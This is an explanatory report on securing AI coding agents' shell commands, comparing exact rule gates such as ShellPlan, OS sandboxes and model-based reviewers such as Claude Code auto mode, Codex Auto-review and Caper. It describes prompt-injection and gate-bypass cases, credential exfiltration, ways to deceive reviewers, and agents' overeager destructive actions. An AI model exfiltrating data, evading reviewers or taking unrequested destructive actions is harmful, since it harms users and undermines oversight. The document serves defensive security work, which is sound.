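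Trail of Bits doubts that this goes far enough. It calls lists of safe commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed", because tools have too many combinations of options for anyone to filter them all. This is a strong argument against approving a program by name and then trying to block its dangerous options, but a weaker one against a gate that permits a few options of `sort` and escalates the others, because whoever writes the gate's rules needs to understand only the options they permit.

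Whoever writes exact rules has to understand the commands exactly. Another of RyotaK's cases involved `xargs`, which runs a second program on a list of items. Claude Code's gate permitted only a few harmless programs in that position. That list was sound, but the gate parsed every `xargs` option as if a value followed it. Some options take no value, so `xargs` ran a word that the gate had treated as one.

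### How ShellPlan checks and runs a command

ShellPlan, which Li published in November 2026, is the most developed attempt to solve both problems. All eight agents in Li's study interpret each command twice. The gate parses the text and approves its own interpretation, then a shell parses the original text again. ShellPlan interprets the command once and runs that interpretation.

Accurate parsing wouldn't be enough on its own. An early version of ShellPlan without detailed rules for each tool approved 32 of 55 test commands in which ordinary tools wrote files or started programs. The later version therefore checks the command, its arguments and, for Git, the repository's settings.

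Suppose an agent wants to search a project for the word "TODO" and sort the results. ShellPlan first compiles the text into a plan, which is a tree of commands. It represents each command as

⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩

where A contains any variables set in front of the command, w₀ is the program's name, w₁ to wₙ are its arguments, and R contains its redirections. The program's name has to appear literally in the text and can't come from a variable. If one command contains another, the inner one becomes a smaller plan within the first. Here the plan has two commands, `grep` and `sort`, with a pipe between them. ShellPlan handles only part of Bash and escalates anything else, including commands that change folder, which leaves some agents' work unfinished.

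Next, ShellPlan checks each command against the policy. The policy must permit the program, and interpreters such as Python always need escalation because they can run anything. For the common reading tools, ShellPlan lists the acceptable options and their values, and limits the number of other arguments. It rejects `sort` options that name an output file or a compression program. It accepts only one file name for `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, because `uniq` would write its output to a second file. Variables set in front of a command can affect only language, time zone and display. Under a read-only policy, a command can redirect its output only to the null device, which discards it.

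Git needs an additional check because a repository's settings can name helper programs. Before starting Git, ShellPlan lists the settings of the repository and of any others nested inside it. It proceeds only if every setting is on a list of safe ones, which excludes hooks, filters, file monitors, external comparison programs and SSH commands. While Git is running, no other command in the same pipeline may write to a file, so the settings can't change after the check. Nieder wanted Git itself to accept only safe settings from a repository, and ShellPlan does much the same from outside. If Git's developers add a new setting, ShellPlan refuses it until somebody puts it on the list.

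If everything passes, ShellPlan fills in the variables and wildcards itself and checks the resulting arguments again, in case one has turned into an option. It also confirms that the program is stored outside the project, so a malicious project can't supply its own version of `grep`. Then, without passing the text to a shell, it starts the program with `execve`, a system call that takes the program's location and a list of arguments.

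A misinterpretation is less dangerous with ShellPlan because it runs the interpretation it approved, so a mistake is more likely to produce a wrong answer than an unapproved action. With an ordinary gate, the shell may do something that the gate never approved. Li found one mistake in ShellPlan, in which a nested command received no input and the result was blank. On recorded agent sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, ShellPlan's output matched Bash's in all 343 comparisons.

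ShellPlan also keeps approval separate from the sandbox. According to OpenAI, an allow rule in Codex lets a command run outside the sandbox, so a user who adds a rule to avoid a prompt also gives up some of the sandbox's protection. ShellPlan's approval never loosens a sandbox, but ShellPlan doesn't supply one either. When Li tested it in Codex in place of the usual shell tool, its commands ran outside Codex's sandbox, under an account with few privileges.

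### What the two theorems guarantee

Li's first theorem is about what ShellPlan starts. If ShellPlan doesn't approve a command, it runs only its own fixed checks, such as the one that lists Git's settings, and opens none of the files named in the command's redirections. If it does approve the command, every process it starts directly is either one of those checks or a command from the plan that has passed inspection, and no part of the command's text reaches a shell. The proof is by induction, because a nested command is always a smaller plan and the same checks apply to it.

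Unlike the first theorem, the second limits what a program does once it is running, provided that ShellPlan has detailed rules for every tool in the plan. The only processes that can result are commands from the plan, ShellPlan's own checks, and helper programs named in trusted settings. The only files that can change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates, Git's index, and any files those helpers write.

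The second theorem assumes that everything outside the project is trustworthy, including the environment variables, the user's settings and the installed programs, and that the attacker controls only the project's files and the text that the agent reads. If the user's settings name a harmful pager, the theorem offers no protection. It also doesn't cover test runners and build tools, which run the project's code, and Li's threat model excludes reading private files.

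The other assumption is that the tools behave as ShellPlan's rules describe, which no proof can establish. Li tested 1,213 options to see whether each one takes the next word as its value, because Claude Code's gate had misread `xargs` on this point. An early round found nine errors, and the final round found none. Li also tried 85 permitted Git settings with nine subcommands, and none of the 765 runs started an outside program. King suspected that some harmless-looking setting would run commands indirectly. Li's result is good evidence against that for the settings tested, though only in one version of Git.

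Li's audits of ShellPlan suggest how much work exact rules take. The first found 15 underlying faults, eight of which affected security. The second, on a revised version, found 18, including six security faults. In the third, all 21 working attacks failed under the read-only policy, but the audit found a gap in the mode that lets commands write to the project. Developers can evidently fix such faults one by one, as supporters of exact rules argue, but even a careful design had many of them. Every tool added to the list will need similar testing, and so will new versions of the tools already on it.

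## The case for confining every command

Rules like ShellPlan's depend on somebody knowing what every permitted option and setting does. People who favor confinement instead assume that any command may run anything, perhaps through an option the rule's author forgot or a setting a new version introduced, so they limit what every process can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this as supervising what an agent is "able to do" rather than what it does.

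A sandbox's limits are easier to specify than a rule about commands. Nobody can check every combination of options, but a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to write a file or open a network connection. The sandbox applies its limits there. Whoever configures it has to decide which folders and servers the agent needs, but doesn't need to know which Git settings can start a program.

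Zed had offered detailed command rules for some time before it added a sandbox to its editor. Its developers explain that a rule that blocks every Git command won't protect a project's Git directory, because the agent can reach the directory through another program.

Zed's example is a deny rule, and an allowlist as strict as ShellPlan's would also block the other program. But even ShellPlan can't guarantee that test runners and build tools are safe to run. The case for confinement is strongest for these tools, which agents need constantly.

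Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid. It also describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step in the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as making the credentials unreadable or blocking the connection.

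### How an operating system confines a process

To write its result to a file, `sort` makes a system call to open that file. The kernel normally checks only whether the user's account has permission. If the process is sandboxed, the kernel also checks the limits on that process, and a denied call returns an error such as "Operation not permitted".

On macOS, the harnesses use Seatbelt, a framework that comes with the system. Codex and Cursor start commands through `sandbox-exec`, which applies a profile listing what the process may do. OpenAI supplies a profile for each of Codex's modes, while Cursor generates one. A typical profile lets a command read most files and write only inside the project.

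Linux offers several mechanisms for confining a command, and harnesses combine them. Bubblewrap is a program that uses a kernel feature called namespaces to give a command its own view of the machine. The view starts empty, and the harness adds folders to it, some of them read-only. Zed's developers point out that without any folders, the command couldn't even find `echo` to run it. Any folder the harness leaves out appears not to exist. A separate network namespace can also cut the command off from the user's network.

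Landlock and seccomp are Linux kernel features that add checks without changing the command's view of the system. Landlock restricts access to files, and seccomp blocks unsafe system calls (requests from programs to the kernel). Seccomp can't filter by file name, so protecting particular folders requires one of the other mechanisms. Codex uses bubblewrap with seccomp and keeps Landlock for systems where that combination won't work. Cursor uses Landlock with seccomp first and falls back to bubblewrap.

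All these limits pass from a process to any process it starts. On Linux, the kernel copies Landlock and seccomp restrictions to the new process, which can add to them but not remove them. A process that starts inside a namespace also stays there by default. Cursor says its Seatbelt profile also covers the full tree of subprocesses.

Suppose that a downloaded project's settings name a malicious program as Git's file monitor. The agent proposes `git status`, the gate approves it as a read-only command, and Git starts the program. Because Git is running in a sandbox, the program is too. The kernel blocks it from adding a line to the user's shell startup file, and if the sandbox has no network access, the program can't contact its author. It can still read whatever the sandbox lets commands read, and it may be able to change the project's files. But the sandbox blocks the other actions even if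 the harness's developers didn't know that file monitors exist.

Sandbox support varies more on Windows. Claude Code and Zed can sandbox commands there only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), Microsoft's Linux environment. Codex has a native Windows sandbox with two versions. According to OpenAI, the stronger version can run commands under separate low-privilege accounts and add firewall rules, while the weaker one isolates the network less well. In June, GitHub (2026) announced local sandboxes for its Copilot agent on macOS, Linux and Windows, using Microsoft's MXC technology.

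### Containers and virtual machines

A container has its own files and installed programs but shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes an option that puts the agent in a container and mounts the project folder at its usual location, so the agent can edit the project but can't see the user's other files.

A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's. Google calls it the strongest isolation available for Gemini CLI, and Anthropic uses it on its servers when Claude runs code in claude.ai chats.

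A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Docker gives each agent a small virtual machine and claims that this leaves "no path back to the host". This claim is slightly overstated, since any folder the user shares with the virtual machine is such a path.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves parts of the program unconfined. Users can confine those parts too by running the entire program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to a whole process.

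For Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, Anthropic chose a virtual machine because it couldn't expect users to judge shell commands. The machine can access only the folder the user selects and the agent's own settings folder, and the user's credentials stay outside. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out and left only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

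Anthropic reports that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, while its own network proxy failed. This favors confinement over gates, which rely on checks that each vendor wrote recently. But every sandbox needs some new code around the established parts, and Zed's developers note that a single bug in that code may be enough to compromise a user.

### Modes, protected files and exceptions

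Codex has three modes: read-only, workspace-write and danger-full-access. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Workspace-write, the default for local work, lets it edit the project and run routine commands there. Danger-full-access removes the sandbox, and OpenAI suggests it for sessions inside a container that already provides the isolation.

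Most sandboxes that let an agent write to the project still protect some files in it. A command that could change Git's settings or hooks could make a program run later, outside the sandbox. Codex keeps the whole Git directory read-only, so it can't commit without leaving the sandbox. Anthropic protects only the hooks and settings inside that directory, so Claude Code can still commit. Zed's agent can't even request permission to write to the Git directory. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, by contrast, lists a repository's Git metadata among the things Copilot's sandboxed commands can write to.

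Some legitimate commands don't work under these limits, so harnesses allow exceptions. Zed and Gemini CLI ask the user to approve specific extra permissions, such as access to one more folder. Claude Code may instead rerun the whole command without the sandbox, after a review by the user or the classifier, depending on the mode. But as in Codex, a saved allow rule that matches the command lets it run unconfined without review. Users and administrators can turn these reruns off.

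They may also have to exempt some tools altogether. For example, the `docker` command doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic warns that an exempted command runs with all of the user's access. If the exemption covers a script in the project, the agent can edit the script and then run it unconfined.

### Why the network matters for reading

Most sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. Cursor also lets its agent read outside the project without asking, though in October 2026 it added a mode that requires approval.

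Because read access is so broad, network limits have to keep secrets on the machine. Anthropic therefore considers a sandbox effective only if it restricts both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. It could also regain blocked network access by changing something on the system if its file access were unrestricted.

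Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of the requested server against a list. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it can check a connection's stated destination but not its contents. Tools that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect at all.

Approving a server also approves everything an agent can do there. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out. Cursor's default list of allowed sites includes github.com, the main package registries, and many others. With this list, users don't have to answer a prompt whenever a project needs a package, but it is much looser than the original sandbox described in Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which blocked commands from the network unless the user approved access or changed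 a setting.

Another precaution is to keep real credentials out of the sandbox. Copilot's sandbox gives commands a placeholder instead of the user's Git login, and a proxy substitutes the real one only in requests to approved destinations. A malicious helper program that copied the placeholder would gain nothing useful. Claude Code offers a similar feature, but users have to name each credential themselves.

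### Defaults in late 2026

The defaults largely determine whether any of this protects a particular user. The table includes Kilo, a coding agent available as a VS Code extension.

| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands | Where those commands can write | Network inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | The project and temporary folders, except Git's directory and agent settings | Off |
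| Zed | On since version 1.14 | The project, except Git's directory | Off until the user grants access |
| Cursor | On in the recommended mode, for commands that can work within it | The project and temporary folders, except Git's hooks and various settings | Only listed sites, including package registries |
| Claude Code | Off | The project and a temporary folder, except Git's hooks and various settings | No sites until the user or classifier approves them |
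| Copilot CLI | Off | The current folder, temporary folders, Git's metadata and some caches | Internet on, local network off |
| Gemini CLI on macOS | Whole-program sandbox off | The project | On |
| Kilo | Off | Only locations the user has allowed | Restricted unless the user changes this |

A user who turns on a sandbox may get less protection than they expect. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that turning on the editor's sandbox doesn't block outbound connections; blocking them requires a separate setting. If the sandbox can't start, Codex and Kilo don't run the command. Claude Code runs it without a sandbox unless the user or an administrator has configured it to exit instead, so a missing Linux package can leave the user with no confinement.

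OpenCode, Pi and mini-SWE-agent had no built-in operating-system sandbox in the versions that Barbaste and colleagues examined. OpenClaw, a more general assistant, can run its tools in a sandbox but doesn't by default. Users of these programs who want a container or virtual machine have to supply it themselves.

Vendors have a commercial reason to turn sandboxes on, since users dislike permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced these prompts by 84%. But a sandbox that breaks a developer's usual tools also produces complaints, and frustrated users may switch it off.

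### Trail of Bits' order of preference

In October 2025, Trail of Bits advised developers of agents to make a sandbox their primary security control. For those who can't, it recommended handlers with named inputs. It advised developers who use neither to cut their lists of approved commands down to the most restrictive few and regularly compare those lists with the catalogs of misusable programs. It also recommended logging every command and involving the user when a series of actions looks suspicious.

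This order reflects how much a developer has to know about each tool. An allowlist requires the most knowledge and a sandbox the least, although Trail of Bits admits that getting a sandbox's permissions right isn't trivial.

ShellPlan, published a year later, weakens the argument against exact rules for reading tools, but not the argument for putting a sandbox first. Developers can also use both rules and a sandbox, as Claude Code does by applying its deny rules to commands inside the sandbox.

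### Unwanted changes inside the project

A sandbox can't detect whether the user wanted what a command did. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a folder and it deletes a week of unsaved experiments, the sandbox has worked as designed, because the agent was allowed to change that folder. Zed's developers acknowledge that telling wanted actions from unwanted ones is a famously hard problem, and say they aren't announcing a solution.

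Supporters of confinement can reply that damage inside a project is usually the easiest to repair. OpenAI advises users to commit their work often so that they can go back a step, and Codex suggests read-only mode for folders without version control. Codex also protects the Git directory, so a confined command can't erase the history that the user would restore from. Claude Code's sandbox leaves most of that directory writable so that the agent can commit, which makes the history less safe. Cowork can mount a folder so that the agent can edit files but not delete them.

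These measures restrict kinds of operation, regardless of why the agent performs them. They also do little to protect uncommitted work and nothing about changes outside the project. According to Visual Studio Code's guide, restoring a project's files doesn't reverse a deployment or a request to an outside service. In the earlier example, an agent deletes branches on a shared server when the user meant only local copies. A sandbox could prevent this mistake by blocking the server, but then the agent couldn't upload the work that the user did want to share.

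## The case for judging each command in context

Exact rules and sandboxes apply the same limits whatever the user asked for. People who favor judging commands in context want a person or a model to check each command against the user's request, because the same command, such as one that deletes branches from a shared server, can be right in one task and harmful in another.

The contents of the project matter too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same `make` command in two projects, so anyone who reads only the command sees no difference. But `make` follows instructions stored in each project's Makefile, which delete only the build folder in one project and delete the source code and Git history in the other.

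### Why people approve almost everything

Users know best what they asked for, so they are the obvious judges of each command. The usual evidence against relying on them is that they approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Wu and colleagues cite this figure, which comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where Anthropic mentions it in passing without explaining how it was measured. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

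Either figure could mean that most commands are harmless. But Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse some requests.

An Anthropic experiment gives firmer evidence of inattention. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something at stake might reject more.

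Approval prompts can also tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the harness had approved the action automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. People mostly report failures, so these counts show how approval fails but not how often.

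### What "always allow" adds

Each permission that a user saves widens what runs without review. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, describe the effect with sets. Let S be the actions that the sandbox permits without approval, and let P be the saved rules π₁ to πₙ. Each rule π covers a set of actions, written ⟦π⟧. The actions that run without approval are then

A(P) = S ∪ ⟦π₁⟧ ∪ … ∪ ⟦πₙ⟧

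and saving one more rule π enlarges this set to

A(P ∪ {π}) = A(P) ∪ ⟦π⟧.

The user reviews one command, but the rule allows every command in ⟦π⟧. Someone who approves a download with `curl` and saves a rule for `curl` has also approved later uploads to any server. The formula doesn't refer to the task, so a permission that made sense for one request still applies to the next. Yang and colleagues also found that text planted in a project can lead an agent on a routine task to request a broader rule than it needs.

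Many users save very broad rules without any such influence. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

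According to OpenAI, Codex users can approve a type of action for the current session only. Claude Code's auto mode ignores allow rules that it recognizes as allowing arbitrary code execution, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will inevitably be incomplete. It says deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply in auto mode.

### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

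Auto mode runs the built-in reading commands without review. It also skips review for edits inside the project, because the user can inspect them through version control. The classifier reviews the remaining shell commands, as well as web requests and file operations outside the project.

It works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. If not, the model receives the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates with the original version:

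| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of overeagerness | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%.

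The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds Claude's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds tool output, since injected instructions usually arrive there. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent found the job number in a search or invented it.

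Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This supports the view that a classifier needs the user's request to judge a command.

A classifier that sees the user's request can still misread it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

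By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more context. It now receives the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, and before an upload it is given information on whether the destination is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

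Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

None of this addresses read-only commands that start a helper program, such as `git status` with a file monitor, because these commands skip the classifier.

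### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Auto-review lets routine work run inside the sandbox without review. When a Codex agent requests permission to run a command outside the sandbox, reach a blocked server or edit a protected location, a second Codex agent reviews the request. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. Otherwise, the reviewer explains why, and the main agent must find a safer way or ask the user.

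In a sample of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues present as illustrative, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewer's approval rate of 99% is higher than the rate for people using Claude Code, so an approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of the review.

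Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, and it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The additional information can explain why an action is necessary, but it can also include text written by an attacker.

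On synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three attack categories. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the refusal rate for prompt injection to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both vendors' systems with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. Anthropic, which commissioned the work, reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. The results are more informative for Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time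 with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for part of that difference. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### CARE's checks of syntax, path and origin

Reviewing every command with a large model is slow, and many commands don't need it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use fixed checks first and consult a model only about unclear cases. CARE strips away wrappers and simple disguises, parses the command, and gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

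- what kind of action the program performs
- which paths it touches, and whether it reads or writes them
- whether it matches any of 139 known dangerous patterns
- whether its structure is suspicious

A pattern from a public catalog such as GTFOBins also counts for more in the pattern score than one the researchers wrote themselves.

CARE adds the scores with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. It allows a command with a total below 0.15 and refuses one that reaches 0.35. For totals in between, it refuses the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough alone, such as a write to a protected path, and otherwise passes the command to a model. In one example, a command that launches another shell scores 0.60 for its kind of action and zero on everything else. The total is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, so the command goes to the model, which correctly refuses it.

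In a test with 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the safe ones. It averaged 2.32 milliseconds per command because only 23 went to the model. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would catch 76 of them and wrongly block about 90 safe ones.

CARE did less well on GTFOBins entries for programs that its rules hadn't drawn on. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 69%, while a model that judged every command scored 84% but blocked more safe commands. CARE's model can also overturn correct decisions by the fixed checks. Of 600 attack commands written by a language model, 37% got past CARE and succeeded when it refused all unclear cases, compared with 52.5% when it consulted its model. Liu and colleagues suspect the rate rose because the same model had written the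 attacks.

CARE takes into account where a command acts but has no access to the user's request or the conversation, so it can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the agent came up with itself.

### Running the command before judging it

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, bases the decision on what a command does when it runs. The agent works in a container without network access. When the agent proposes a command, Caper takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command, and records its system calls and those of any program it starts. Caper temporarily withholds the output and uses the record to write a short report of which files changed, which secrets the processes read and which connections they attempted.

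A model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In one test, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers, so the model refused. Because Caper also traces child processes, it should catch changes made by a helper program that Git starts, even though the command doesn't mention the helper.

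Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. Other researchers built SABER, which contains 682 suitable tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm. Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext from tasks by Zhong and colleagues. It has 102 tasks in which a tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the tool there is a mistake.

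They compared Caper with six other systems. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to flag unsafe text or actions. YoloFS, by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent undo changes.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
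| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same reviewing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures for auto mode therefore don't describe the classifier that Anthropic deploys. Caper's advantage was much larger on YoloFS-Ext, where the researchers had hidden the harm from anyone reading the command. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring before using it, but Caper had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring too.

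In further tests without the report, Caper's reviewing model let 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Using observed effects instead reduced that to 1.0%.

With the report, the reviewer did even better when it saw the command but not the user's request. Harm fell to 1.0%, and the reviewer blocked no twins. YoloFS-Ext is therefore strong evidence for watching what commands do, but not for comparing them with the request. Its harmful tools always damage a file that the task doesn't involve, which is suspicious whatever the user wanted.

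Giving agents the reasons for a refusal also helped them finish safely. When Caper rejected a deployment tool that overwrote source code, the agent copied the files itself. On YoloFS-Ext, agents safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 17.6% without approval. On SABER, however, safe completions fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, as agents more often declined or stopped to ask.

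### Keeping changes aside until the user reviews them

YoloFS leaves the final decision to the user but postpones it. It is a file system that sits between the agent and the real files and stores the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes together.

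Reading a secret is different because nobody can undo it. YoloFS therefore pauses a program that tries to open a sensitive file and asks the user whether to allow it. The answer can become a rule for that path, which then applies to any command that tries to open it. A saved rule about one file is much easier to understand than one about `python`.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted changes such as the deletion of a source folder during a deployment as part of the job, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and both completed nearly all the tasks. Codex also needed 0.4.

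YoloFS did worse in Wu and colleagues' comparison, partly because their version left out its main protections. It didn't block any access, and they judged the changes before the user's review. The 35.3% for YoloFS-Ext is therefore the share of tasks in which the user would still have had damage to find. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 runs, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing. An agent that has just run a command evidently isn't a reliable judge of the result. It is also unknown whether users would examine a long list of changes more carefully than a series of prompts, since Zhong and colleagues used an automated script instead of real users.

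### Errors, deception and delay

Critics of model judges can argue from these error rates that a reviewer that misses 7% or 17% of dangerous actions will eventually let a serious one through, and that nobody can predict which. Supporters reply that for most users the alternative is a person who approves almost everything. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and doesn't recommend it as a substitute for human review of critical infrastructure.

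Attackers can also deceive the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees. A model that hides its intentions might write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. Caper's reports can contain text from a project's files, so an attacker could plant instructions to the reviewer in those files. Caper tells the reviewer to treat everything in a report as evidence and never as instructions, but neither benchmark included an attacker who knew how Caper worked. Good evidence also doesn't make up for a weak reviewer. When the reviewer was a less capable model, the report greatly reduced false alarms but not harm.

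Caper's reviewer typically takes 3.2 seconds, and the snapshot and tracing add about half a second to each approved command. Nearly all the delay comes from the model, which took just as long without a report. This is slow compared with a rule-based gate, though exact rules can leave more work unfinished. Claude Code and Codex save time by reviewing only some actions, but Caper can't skip a command just because it looks harmless.

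A trial run may also differ from the real one. Caper partly avoids this problem because it runs an approved command only once and keeps the result that the reviewer saw. But the trial has no network access, so a command that needs a server may fail, and opening the network would let some effects escape before the review. A malicious program might detect the container and do nothing harmful there, or spread its damage over several commands that each look harmless. It could also plant a program that runs later. Caper instructs its reviewer to look for changes of this kind, and it would trace the planted program if the agent triggered it in a later command. It would not trace the program if the user ran the project outside the container.

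## Can the dangerous uses of ordinary tools be listed?

The answer to the dispute over exact rules depends on whether anyone can list what ordinary tools can do. If so, a fast and predictable gate would be enough for much of an agent's work. If not, rules will keep failing in ways their authors didn't foresee, and users will have to rely on a sandbox or a reviewer.

### Flaws in Claude Code's lists

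The oldest evidence comes from flaws that researchers reported in finished products. When vendors fix such a flaw, they usually publish an advisory with a number from CVE, a public catalog of known software flaws. Two of Claude Code's advisories show different ways a list can fail.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its entry for the first flaw on 15 August 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands" in Claude Code. An attacker who got text into Claude Code's context could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without asking the user first. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4.

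The second dates from 3 December 2025. According to MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), Claude Code's read-only check parsed some commands incorrectly because of errors involving short options and a variable that sets how the shell separates words, so an attacker could run any program. This failure did not depend on which commands were on the check's list. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) credits the report to RyotaK, who found eight ways around the check. Anthropic closed them in version 1.0.93.

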